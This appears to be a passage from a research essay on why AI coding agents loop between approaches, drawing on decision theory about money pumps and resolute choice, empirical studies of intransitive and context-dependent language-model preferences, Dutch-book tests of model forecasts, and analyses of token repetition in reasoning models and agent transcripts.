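The naive chooser would never plan to end at (A, 45), because (A, 60) is available and better. But it might plan to switch twice and stop at C. When it gets there, (A, 60) is no longer available, so it chooses whichever it prefers of the two remaining plans, (C, 50) and (A, 45).

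If refusing a swap ends the offers, the sophisticated chooser avoids the loop. It knows that at the third opportunity it would swap (C, 50) for (A, 45). Switching at the second would therefore lead to (A, 45), and it prefers (B, 55), so it would refuse. Switching at the first therefore leads to (B, 55), which it prefers to (A, 60), so it switches once and stops.

Rabinowicz found that this escape fails when the offers keep coming. At the last opportunity, the agent will switch, whatever it is working on. One step earlier, it knows that it will switch once in total if it stays now and twice if it switches now. Two switches take it one place further round the circle than one, which it always prefers, so it switches. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so the agent can go round the whole loop despite foreseeing it. This holds for any number of opportunities, as long as the charges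 never outweigh the preferences.

A coding agent is usually in this second situation. The date library is still available two minutes after the agent decides against it, and nobody has to keep the offer open as the stubborn trader does in Rabinowicz's story.

A technical objection to this argument is that it assumes the agent would keep trusting its future choices even after making one that backward induction forbids. Gustafsson avoids this problem with a different series of offers, in which the agent pays at the start. In coding terms, suppose the agent can spend one minute on a setting that locks it into A. If it declines, it can move to C. If it declines that too, it makes a final choice between A and B. Neither of these later steps takes any time.

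Working backwards again, the agent would take B over A at the end, so in the middle it would take C, which it prefers to B. At the start, then, it is choosing between C and a locked-in A that takes a minute. It prefers A to C by more than it minds losing a minute, so it locks in A. But it could have had A without spending the minute by saying no each time. An agent like this doesn't loop, but it loses time protecting itself from its own later choices.

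The resolute chooser does best, provided it finds at least one result acceptable when it considers all of them together. Rabinowicz calls a circle "benign" if there is such a result and "vicious" if there isn't, in which case even a resolute agent has no plan to commit to.

### Why it matters whether the agent looks back

The sophisticated chooser looks ahead carefully but ignores its past choices. When it is at (C, 50) and considers switching to A, it gives no weight to having recently had A with 60 minutes left. Gustafsson states the assumption behind this as decision-tree separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach.

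A separable agent gives no weight to options that are gone, but it may remember everything and use the past to predict the future. People sometimes mistake separability for a lack of memory.

An agent that rejects separability can use its record to break the loop. At (C, 50) it reads that it started on A with 60 minutes, concludes that another switch would put it back on A with less time and nothing gained, and stays on C. The main objection to the argument is therefore that circular preferences aren't enough to produce a loop, because an agent that can see its past choices can refuse the switch that would complete it. Edward McClennen, the philosopher who developed the idea of resolute choice, thinks that rational agents do this, because keeping to plans leaves you better off, by your own standards, than reopening every question.

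Gustafsson's answer is to ask how exactly the agent manages to stay on C.

- It might still prefer to switch and stay anyway. Then it is acting against everything it cares about at that moment.
- Making the plan might have changed its preferences. Then it escaped by giving up the circle, which rather concedes that the circle was the problem.
- The plan might have made it unable to switch. Then it faced a different problem, one with a lock in it.
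- It might dislike having been pumped. But the 60 minutes are gone whatever it does now, so it is letting a sunk cost decide.

The sunk-cost reply proves less than it seems to, because an agent that notices it has looped once has evidence about what it is likely to do next. Otherwise, I would call this a good case against treating resoluteness as a requirement of rationality.

 Even a separable agent may use that.

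For options the agent can't rank, a milder rule is enough, under which the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers something else. This stops it from switching back and forth between A and B without requiring it to act against a preference. Bratman thinks there is rational pressure to do roughly this. Gustafsson doubts that it is a requirement, because it is hard to say what is wrong with switching to something you don't consider worse.

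Rabinowicz takes a middle position. He holds that keeping to plans is a useful ability that people have to different degrees, but that someone who lacks it can still decide rationally at each moment. He compares such a person to a married couple with shared savings. They start with x. The wife prefers y to x, so she pays to swap. Her husband prefers z to y, so he pays to swap again. She prefers x to z, so she pays to get x back. The couple now has x again and less money, although neither of them has circular preferences.

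The comparison fits a language model that software calls afresh at every step, where the remaining time corresponds to the shared savings. It leaves open whether the loop shows one incoherent agent or several coherent ones. That depends on whether the whole system or each call counts as the agent.

Whichever view of rationality is right, a loop of this kind can occur only when the agent's preferences are circular, changing or incomplete, and when nothing holds it to an earlier choice. An agent that never loops may therefore still have circular preferences.

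### Reversals that a full record doesn't cure

If incoherent preferences cause a loop, the loop should be able to continue even when the agent is well informed. The agent could be given a complete record of what it tried, told that each switch takes five minutes, and reminded that it has learned nothing since it last worked on A. It should still switch, because the next approach still looks better, or at least no worse. An agent that was looping only because it had lost track of its work should stop once it has this information.

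If the agent keeps looping when it has the record, that is evidence against forgetting as the cause. Stopping is weaker evidence that its preferences are coherent, since an agent with incoherent preferences could use the record to refuse the last switch.

The pattern of switches should also depend on the kind of preference. If the agent's preferences are stable but circular, it should move through at least three approaches in the same order each time and stop once the penalty for switching outweighs the preference. If its preferences depend on context, reordering the same facts should change its choice. If it can't rank its options, its switches should follow no fixed order, a slightly larger penalty should make little difference, and a simple tie-breaking rule should end the loop.

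Exact repeats, such as Gemini's second `sudo` command, fit this view badly, because the agent isn't moving to an option it likes better.

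## Evidence that models' preferences shift with wording, order and context

The incoherence view can be right only if models have preferences that form a cycle, change during a task or leave some options unranked. Researchers test for such preferences by repeatedly asking a model to choose between two options and checking whether its answers are consistent. Few of the questions involve coding.

### Choices that no single ranking explains

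*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on four tasks. Given two items, the models had to choose which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, or which isotope has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, giving 1,225 pairs. The models saw every pair repeatedly, in both orders and in four wordings, with random letters as labels.

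Anyone who answers a little randomly will sometimes contradict themselves, so a few circular answers prove nothing. The test is whether one ranking plus random noise could have produced the whole set. Take the three ways of fixing the date bug again: the regular expression (A), the library (B) and the new parser (C). Suppose a model picks B over A 70% of the time, and C over B 80% of the time. If a single noisy ranking is behind these choices, the model must pick C over A at least 80% of the time. This condition is strong stochastic transitivity:

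p(C over A) ≥ max[p(C over B), p(B over A)], whenever both terms on the right are at least ½

Suppose each approach has a hidden score, and at each choice the model adds random noise to both scores and picks the higher. If the noise is always of the same kind, the odds depend only on the gap between the scores, and a wider gap makes the choice more lopsided. The gap between C and A is the sum of the other two gaps, so that choice must be at least as lopsided as either of the others. A model that picks C over A only 65% of the time breaks this rule, and at 40% its preferences also form a cycle.

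Chawla and colleagues averaged the shortfall over all triples of items and compared it with the shortfall in 1,000 simulated datasets generated from a single ranking. In nearly every case, the models' shortfall was larger than in the simulations. A bias towards the first option or a reaction to one wording might have caused this, so they repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of order and wording. The excess remained in all eight.

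The size of the departure from a single ranking varied a lot. The typical excess was 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities and 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. With this many answers, even a trivial departure is statistically significant.

The argument also assumes that every option is equally noisy. Suppose a model's ratings of A and B are steady but its rating of C varies widely. It might pick B over A 99% of the time and B over C only 75% of the time, although it rates C lowest on average. This breaks the rule even though the model has a single ranking. But normally distributed noise can't produce a cycle of majority choices, even if it is uneven, and some of the violations are cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B favoured sacrificing a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman before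 the athlete.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several rankings, each consistent, and that each answer draws on one of them. The idea comes from voting theory, where consistent rankings can form a circle when combined, as the three criteria for the date bug did. A model that used the rankings from those three criteria equally often would pick B over A two-thirds of the time, and likewise C over B and A over C. A model might have several rankings because it learned from millions of authors who disagree with each other.

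The researchers fitted mixtures of up to five rankings, allowing for random answers, and calculated the effective number of rankings. A single ranking counts as 1, two equally common rankings as 2, and two rankings split 70–30 as about 1.8.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
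| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

\* The fitting procedure did not settle properly.

A single ranking is enough, or nearly enough, in nine of the 28 cases. In the other 19, a mixture of rankings usually predicted choices between unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, and it helped most on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. The highest counts of rankings are less reliable, because on artificial data the method worked well with up to four rankings but worse with five.

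A mixture of rankings doesn't fully explain the inconsistency either. Modeling Gemma 4 31B's answers to the moral dilemmas takes only one ranking, yet those answers still break the transitivity rule by about 3 points more than noise can explain.

The factual tasks are more useful for thinking about agents. DeepSeek-R1 14B usually ranks Denver 41st among the 50 cities, but two of its less common rankings put it third. The rankings differ because the model's knowledge is patchy and different parts of it come out at different times, not because its values conflict. Whether a date library can handle two-digit years is also a factual question, so an agent could waver over it without having odd preferences.

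Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found much less support for mixtures of rankings. They asked five widely used models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. Each model made choices at six levels of severity and in two orders, giving 60 sets of choices in total. A single ranking fitted the majority choices in 36 sets (60%), but a mixture of rankings fitted only 13 (22%).

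The more flexible account does worse because the single-ranking test checks only which option wins each pair, while the mixture test also constrains the percentages. If a model picks C over B 90% of the time and B over A 90% of the time, the mixture account requires at least 80% of its draws to rank the three as C, B, A. The model must then pick C over A at least 80% of the time. A model that does so only 60% of the time passes the single-ranking test but fails the mixture test.

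When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over severity and order, a mixture fit four of the five models. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over order and wording, so pooling may have made the mixture appear to fit better than it does there too. Wasson and colleagues, however, read the models' choices from the probabilities of the first word fragment, before any reasoning, and models may choose differently after reasoning.

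### What a mixture would do to an agent

Suppose an agent does work this way. One ranking puts the library first and the other puts the regular expression first, and every step draws one of them independently, with odds of 70 to 30. The favourite then differs between two adjacent steps with probability

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

In a 50-step run the agent would change its mind about 21 times. It would hardly finish anything.

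The draws probably aren't independent, though. Chawla and colleagues asked each question without showing the model its earlier answers. By step 10 of a run, the context may hold nine steps of work on the library, and models tend to continue what their context shows. If the agent keeps its current ranking at nine steps out of ten and draws a new one at the tenth, the chance of a change falls to 4.2% per step, or about two changes in 50 steps.

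If the agent drew one ranking at the start of a run and kept it, it would never switch approaches during that run. Two separate runs on the same bug would still favour different approaches 42% of the time. Hägele and colleagues measured this kind of variation between runs, which doesn't produce a loop. A mixture of rankings can therefore explain cycling only if something in the run keeps bringing the other ranking back.

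### Order, praise and the surrounding task

The order of the options could change which one a model picks. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini a request and two tool listings, and had them call one of the tools. When the listings were identical, both models picked the first roughly 86% of the time. In a separate exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first listing only 21% of the time.

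In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) interpret order effects as a sign of indifference. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" but has no preference may always answer "A". They could predict the model's other choices better when they averaged over both orders, as you'd expect if order mostly affects choices between options the model values equally.

Wang's results partly fit this. Nano's preference for one position vanished when one of the tools didn't cover the region or language the request needed. But praise affected nano's choices even when a tool was unsuitable. Adding phrases like "A world-class weather forecast tool" raised a tool's share by about 43 points. It also raised how often nano chose a tool whose numeric limit was too small for the job, from 16% to 51%.

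Other studies also find that order and labels affect models' choices. In *BiasBusters* (2025), seven models chose among tools that do the same thing, and 30–40% of the selection probability would have to shift for them to choose each tool equally often. Some models mainly favoured a position, while others mainly favoured particular tools. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models choose investments in an economically coherent way, but often weight identical portfolios differently when the labels or positions change. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order in which they presented moral violations, the ranking, or the set of choices that contradicted it, changed in 26 of 30 comparisons.

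An order effect makes an agent switch approaches only if the order changes during the run. If a list of approaches stays fixed at the top of the context, a model that favours the first one will favour it at every step. The agent might switch if the scaffold rewrote the list, or if working on an approach moved its description to a different part of the context. None of these studies tested either possibility.

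The task a model is doing can affect its choices more than the wording of the question does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same choices on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task significantly changed its comparisons of countries in 37% of tests. Rewording the question did so in 10%, and changing the randomness of the output did so in 5%.

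The same study also had the models rank 50 outcomes, such as saving lives, gaining money or preventing an AI's shutdown. About 61% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two of the tasks. The overall order changed little, with an average correlation of 0.96, so most of the changes were between outcomes ranked close together. Trhlik and colleagues note that they can't separate a change in what the model prefers from a change in what it thinks the user wants. The second is possible because a Reddit post and a school essay call for different things.

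A coding agent stays on one task, so its context changes less than this. The closest evidence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who tested the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini after giving them software-engineering material from SWE-bench. The preferences hardly changed, however much of the material came first. This is some evidence against drift in long technical contexts. But the questions were about things like saving a child from a terminal illness, which were unrelated to the material, whereas an agent's history is full of information about the approaches it is choosing between.

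### Bets that lose whatever happens

A Dutch book is the equivalent of a money pump for incoherent probabilities. It is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and someone will accept it only if their probabilities are inconsistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns, with each question in a separate session, and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against the answers.

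In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a return would fall just below zero and a 38.33% chance that it would fall just above. It gave the two ranges together an 81.67% chance, when the sum is 78.33%. Someone who bets on the two separate ranges and against the combined one profits whatever the return is, by about 1.1 cents for each dollar staked.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less across the models. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise a model's incoherence tenfold.

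These are forecasts, so they don't show that a model has circular preferences. But an agent has to estimate whether each approach will work. If irrelevant text changes those estimates, the agent may drop an approach and later return to it even though its goal hasn't changed.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a reason to expect these shifts from any model that learns by predicting text. Suppose half the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, each in a recognisable style. A perfect predictor might put the claim at 70% in a context that resembles the first author and at 30% in one that resembles the second. Both numbers are correct predictions of what the text will say next. But a bettor who can choose the style of the question can sell a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 70 cents, buy the same bet for 30, and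 keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the predictor is already perfect.

In experiments on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the guaranteed profit reached 15 cents per dollar when Dragonevskiy changed the format of a question or negated it. The answers were nearly coherent within one format. This suggests that an agent's preferences would stay steady while the style of its context stays the same, but may change when a long error log or a different kind of document is added.

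All of these bets are calculated from answers that the models gave separately. None of the studies cited here offers a model a series of actual trades, like the dean's three contracts, to see whether the model would pay to end up where it started.

### Whether larger models are more coherent

The main evidence against the view that models' preferences are incoherent comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world. They then looked for cycles among triples, where a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. The rate fell steeply as models got larger, to below 1% in the largest. A single set of scores also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. If that trend held everywhere, circular preferences would be a poor explanation for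 loops in today's much stronger agents.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a later study, supports the main point. A single ranking predicted 94% of unseen choices across seven recent models, and the checks for cycles passed. The paper mainly examines the gap between such preferences and what the models then do, so even a consistent ranking may not reveal much about an agent's actions.

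*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a harder test. The researchers took 100 statements from the earlier study, wrote seven versions of each with less or more of whatever makes it attractive, and compared every version with the same 30 rival statements. A coherent model should pick a better version over the rivals at least as often as a worse one. When the models compared two versions directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. But when they compared the versions with the rivals, only about 60% of the sets of seven showed no drop in how often the models picked the statement as it improved.

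Larger models weren't always more coherent. With reasoning off, the share of sequences without a dip was 25% for GPT-5.4-nano, 54% for the mid-sized GPT-5.4-mini and 41% for the full GPT-5.4. With reasoning on, the figures were 58%, 74% and 59%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best result, 80%. The test is strict, since one small dip fails a whole sequence, and three sizes of one model family are too few to overturn a trend across 23 models. Trhlik and colleagues found that, of their five models, the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the preferences that depended most on the task.

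Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the options being compared. It is easier to be consistent about nuclear war and ten dollars than about two decent answers to the same question, where cycle rates are higher. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had models judge long answers and found cycles in 4.7% of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. Mazeika and colleagues also tested GPT-4o. An agent's choice between two plausible fixes for one bug is much more like a choice between two decent answers than one between war and money.

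### From single choices to agent runs

None of the studies cited here links measured preference cycles to loops in agent runs. The tool-choice experiments come closest, but they score only single selections, made before the agent has done any work that could be undone.

Models contradict themselves most when the options are nearly equal in value, but that is also when they have the least reason to give something up to switch. A forced choice shows which option a model picks and how reliably, but not what it would give up to get it, and the self-pump depends on both. To test the link directly, someone would have to measure an agent's choices among approaches to one bug, penalize each switch, and check whether the agents with the most circular choices are the ones that loop.

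## The view that loops are repeated text, not repeated decisions

A language model learns by predicting how a text continues, and when a text contains the same line three times, the most likely next line is often that line again. A loop that arises this way is no evidence of what the agent prefers, because tests of a model's preferences rely on the assumption that it weighs its options before it acts.

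### Repetition before agents

Language models repeated themselves well before they had tools. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) traces the wide interest in the problem to Holtzman and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that a model tends to write bland, repetitive text when it sticks to its most likely words. Xu and colleagues found in 2022 that each repetition of a sentence in the context raises the chance that the model will write that sentence once more. Induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described the same year, could produce this effect. These components of the network find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it.

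The problem faded as models grew and their training data improved. It came back with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues ran nine open reasoning models on problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, and sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

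A response counted as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times. The rule is strict to exclude harmless repetition, such as a long formula that the model needs repeatedly. When the researchers relaxed it to a run of 10 tokens occurring 10 times, the looping share for one small model rose from 30% to 84%, but nearly all the extra cases they read were harmless.

All nine models looped at temperature 0. Within a family, the smaller models looped more:

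| Family | 1.5B parameters | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 (1.5B, 7B) and its teacher, QwQ-32B | 30% | 10% | 4% |

The second row is more useful because the OpenThinker3 models are students of QwQ-32B, meaning they trained on text it wrote. A student that learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop about as rarely as the teacher. The smallest student looped more than seven times as often, so most of its loops must come from mistakes in what it learned.

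That same student also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of its responses to the hardest and 13% of its responses to the easiest. Two models from Microsoft's Phi-4 family looped more on easier problems. They would often find the answer and then get stuck announcing how they would present it, which happens more on problems a model can solve.

### How an easy step beats the right one

Copying can't explain how a loop begins, because there is nothing to copy yet. Pipis and colleagues offer two mechanisms, one of which can be explained with simple arithmetic.

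Suppose the teacher's text often reaches a point where the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to restate something the other 30%. Restating is easy to learn because it looks the same in every problem. The correct step depends on the problem. Say there are five equally common kinds of problem, each with its own correct step, and the student can't tell them apart. All it can learn is how often each step occurs overall:

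restating: 0.30

each of the five forward steps: 0.70 × 1/5 = 0.14

These probabilities fit the training text best for a student that can't distinguish the problems. The student gives 70% of its probability to moving forward, as the teacher does. But no single forward step gets more than 14%, so under greedy decoding the student restates. Restating returns it to the same point with nearly the same probabilities, so it restates again.

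If the easy action has probability p and the student confuses n forward steps, each of those steps gets probability (1 − p)/n. When p is 0.3, confusing three steps is enough to make the easy action the most likely one, because each forward step gets 0.7/3, or about 0.23.

The researchers then checked that a trained network does this. They built puzzles with a start, a junction, and five paths leading from the junction, one of which ends at the goal. Training examples moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the trained network often bounced between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.5% of new puzzles, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random. When the paths were shorter, which makes the correct path easier to learn, the looping almost disappeared.

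### Why a higher temperature helps without curing it

A temperature of T replaces each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T). Applied to the numbers above, this gives:

| Temperature | Restates | Takes the correct step | Takes one of the four wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 42% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 56% |

Raising the temperature weakens the loop quickly, but most of the freed probability goes to wrong steps. Even at an extreme temperature, where all six options become equally likely, the student would take the correct step only 17% of the time, compared with 70% for the teacher.

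The puzzles show the same limit. In one version, some training examples included a wrong path and the return from it, so the network could learn to recover. At temperature 1 it reached the goal in 72% of puzzles, and its walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

On an AIME problem about sorting letters into pairs, the 1.5B student got stuck repeating that each pair is in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the response just before the final loop and had both the student and its teacher continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's contained a useful idea. At temperature 1, the counts were 32 and 8.

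Agents show a similar partial benefit. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues adjusted the temperature during a run, and the loop rate fell from 26.7% to 22.9% for an 8B model and from 13.7% to 8.2% for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

### Small biases that persist

The other mechanism can cause loops without a hard step. Pipis and colleagues changed the puzzle so that the training examples chose among the five paths at random, went to the end, and started over if the goal wasn't there. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained network's probabilities were slightly off, and in the same direction on each visit to the junction. In 80% of consecutive visits, its most probable path was the same as before. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable path, however small its lead, so the network kept returning to the same dead end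 and solved only 44% of puzzles. With some randomness it solved about 99%, and at temperature 1 its walks were as short as the teacher's.

The network's second-ranked path also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits, even though it never took that path under greedy decoding. Copying its previous choice can't explain this, so the network learned at least part of the bias.

The fix was cheap. When the training examples slightly favoured paths not yet tried, the network stopped revisiting paths altogether under greedy decoding.

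Copying does play a part once a loop has started. In two real responses that ended in endless loops, the probability of the most likely next token climbed towards 1 after the final loop began. A small amount of looping in the training data may be enough to cause this. In the version of the puzzles with the hard turn, one looping example per thousand made the network nearly certain to keep looping after it had looped for a while.

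A looping history may also cause a stronger model to get stuck. On another AIME problem, the student made an error, ran into a contradiction, and started over several times. The teacher found the error in all five attempts when it took over at the first contradiction, but got stuck in all five when it took over after many rounds of the student's looping. The student was working on a different step by then, so the history may not be the only reason the teacher got stuck.

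In agents, the build-up seems to start early. Duan and colleagues tracked the entropy of an agent's actions, a measure of how unpredictable they are. In runs that ended in a loop, entropy drifted below the normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began. Copying exact repeats can't explain that early part of the decline, because the repeats hadn't happened yet.

### What a failed call does to the next one

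Unlike a mathematics response, an agent's context contains an error message after a failed call, which gives the model a reason to do something else. Gumaan tested whether that reason is strong enough to change what the model does.

The study's main quantity is corrective gain:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C ⊕ (a, o))

Here a is a call that fails, o is the error message and C is the context before the attempt. A positive G means that recording the failure made the model less likely to write the call again, as the scaffold's designer intended, and a negative G means that it made a repeat more likely. G is measured in nats, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7.

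Gumaan measured this in a simulated office with twelve tools, where a failing call might use `find_contacts` instead of `find_contact`, and in short Python programs with one deliberate error. The result was negative for all six models. In the office, it averaged −17.4 nats for a whole call, or about one nat per token, so each token of the failed call became, on average, roughly 2.8 times as likely as before.

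A second measure is how the model divides its probability among the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. The failed call's share rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. With greedy decoding, the models would have written the failed call word for word in none of the cases before the attempt and in 19% after it, averaged across models. The rate after the attempt was 43% for SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model, but zero for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B.

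To find out what causes the rise, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without mentioning success or failure. This splits the effect in two:

−G = Δ_copy + Δ_meaning

Δ_copy is the increase in the call's log-probability when the context already contains that call and the neutral reply. Δ_meaning is the further change when the error message replaces the neutral reply. For Qwen2.5-0.5B in the office setting, Δ_copy was 9.9 nats and Δ_meaning was 4.0, for a total of 13.9. On average across the six models, Δ_copy made up 83% of the total.

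If the meaning of the error message had strongly discouraged the models from repeating the call, Δ_meaning would be well below zero. In the office it was slightly above zero, perhaps because the message repeats the tool's name and arguments. In the Python programs it was slightly below zero, so the meaning had some effect there, but far too little to offset the copying.

Changes to the error message confirm this. A longer message that named the correct argument made no measurable difference to the likelihood of a repeat. Quoting the failed call in the message, as Python does by default, made a repeat 0.7 nats more likely. A second identical failure added 3.3 nats.

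The design probably makes the effect look larger than it is in practice. Gumaan constructed the failing calls by rule so that every model got the same ones, and no model would have written any of them under greedy decoding beforehand. Their probabilities therefore had more room to rise than in a real run, where the model has just chosen the failed call, so that call was already likely.

### Four remedies in free runs

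Gumaan also let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 office tasks on its own, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. The runs compared the standard transcript with four changes and one combination:

| What the scaffold does after a failure | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failed call | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message (standard) | 31% | 29% | 42% |
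| Same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Describes the failure without quoting the call | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keeps everything but bans the failed string | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Describes the failure and bans the string | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Deletes the attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |

The description is a short note such as "attempt 1 failed", with the tool's name and the type of error. In the earlier measurements, replacing the call with such a note removed 76% of the unwanted rise in probability. A note that said only that the attempt had failed, with no diagnosis, worked at least as well, which fits the idea that the text of the call itself causes the rise.

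The software enforces the ban during generation. Once the model has written all of a banned call except its last token, the software sets that token's probability to zero. Blocking the first token would be simpler, but it would also rule out the corrected call, which usually begins the same way.

However, banning a string doesn't make the model change its decision. In one run under the standard transcript, the model wrote a malformed `write_file` call and then repeated it until it ran out of steps. With the ban, it kept making the same call but appended pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The run's repeat count fell to zero, but the agent was no closer to finishing.

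With the instruction, the agent solved 14 of 24 tasks instead of 10, even though the instruction's effect on repeats couldn't be distinguished from zero. Gumaan doesn't explain the gain, and I wouldn't put much weight on it with so few tasks. None of the other changes improved success. This model has bigger problems than looping, since in 18% of its actions it wrote ordinary prose where the scaffold expected a call.

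Deleting the attempt does worst because it restores the old context. The 80% is close to the maximum, since the first failure in a run can't be a repeat. An agent that makes the same failing call five times scores 80%.

That comparison is more favorable to the standard transcript than the negative corrective gain is. The agent repeated itself far less when it could see the failed call than when it had no record of it. Copying explains, at most, roughly the difference between the 31% repeat rate with the standard transcript and the 16% with a description, and in a sample this small that difference could be chance. The other repeats must have another cause. Gumaan points out that a model can also work out the same wrong call again, because the goal and the tool descriptions that led to it are still in the context.

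### Whether larger models do it

Gumaan's models were very small by current standards, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Within each family, the effect was weaker in the larger model because it copied less, not because it made better use of the error message. A straight line through the results for the six models predicts that the effect would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time moves that estimate to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on it.

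Some evidence from an 8-billion-parameter model counts against this view. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B repeated its last completed call in 3.3% of samples when the record was visible and in 48.8% when they removed it. Most of those calls had succeeded, and a model may treat a successful call differently from a failed one. Still, if copying were the main cause of repetition in that model, repeats should have been more common with the record visible.

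The closest test on very large models concerns errors in general. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total over many turns. They then edited the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, answering without reasoning first, were nearly perfect when the history was clean but got worse as the share of errors rose. Qwen3 models that did reason first stayed steady even when every earlier answer was wrong, and judging by their written reasoning, they didn't refer back to those answers.

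The sums were different each turn, so this measures how readily a model continues a pattern of mistakes, not how readily it repeats calls. If reasoning protects against both, copying should matter less in current agents, most of which reason before they act. But current agents still loop, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on phones.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that model family, describes an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro that played Pokémon. As its context grew well past 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The report calls this observation anecdotal and gives no figure for how often it happened.

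### The same words or the same approach

In token-level repetition, an agent repeats text, such as a command that already appears in its context. In decision-level cycling, it returns to an earlier approach, whether or not it uses the same words. Copying from the context can explain token-level repetition quite well, but how much of decision-level cycling it explains depends on how closely the agent's wording matches the earlier text.

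Suppose our agent with the date bug alternates between the regular expression and the date library. If it makes the same two edits each time, copying could still be responsible, because the pair of edits is itself a longer piece of repeated text. An induction head copies what followed the current text the last time it appeared, so once the library edit has followed the regular-expression edit, it is more likely to do so again.

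Copying can't explain a loop in which the agent writes new code and gives new reasons at every switch, because there is no string to copy. Copying should even make the agent less likely to leave the library, since the context is by then full of library code. If it leaves anyway, there must be another cause, such as a change in how it ranks the two approaches or a new plan that ignores the old one.

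Some repetition falls between these cases because the wording changes but the approach doesn't. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that each token in a new reply attends heavily to tokens at about the same position in the model's earlier replies, even when the replies differ in content. This suggests that the model uses its own past answers as a template. Qwen3-8B, Llama3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini all scored higher on average across eight kinds of task when the scaffold kept only recent turns.

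However, attention patterns show which text a model attends to and don't prove that it imitates that text. Trimming the history also changes more than how much text the model can copy. GPT-4o-mini did best with its full history on two of the eight tasks, household chores and online shopping.

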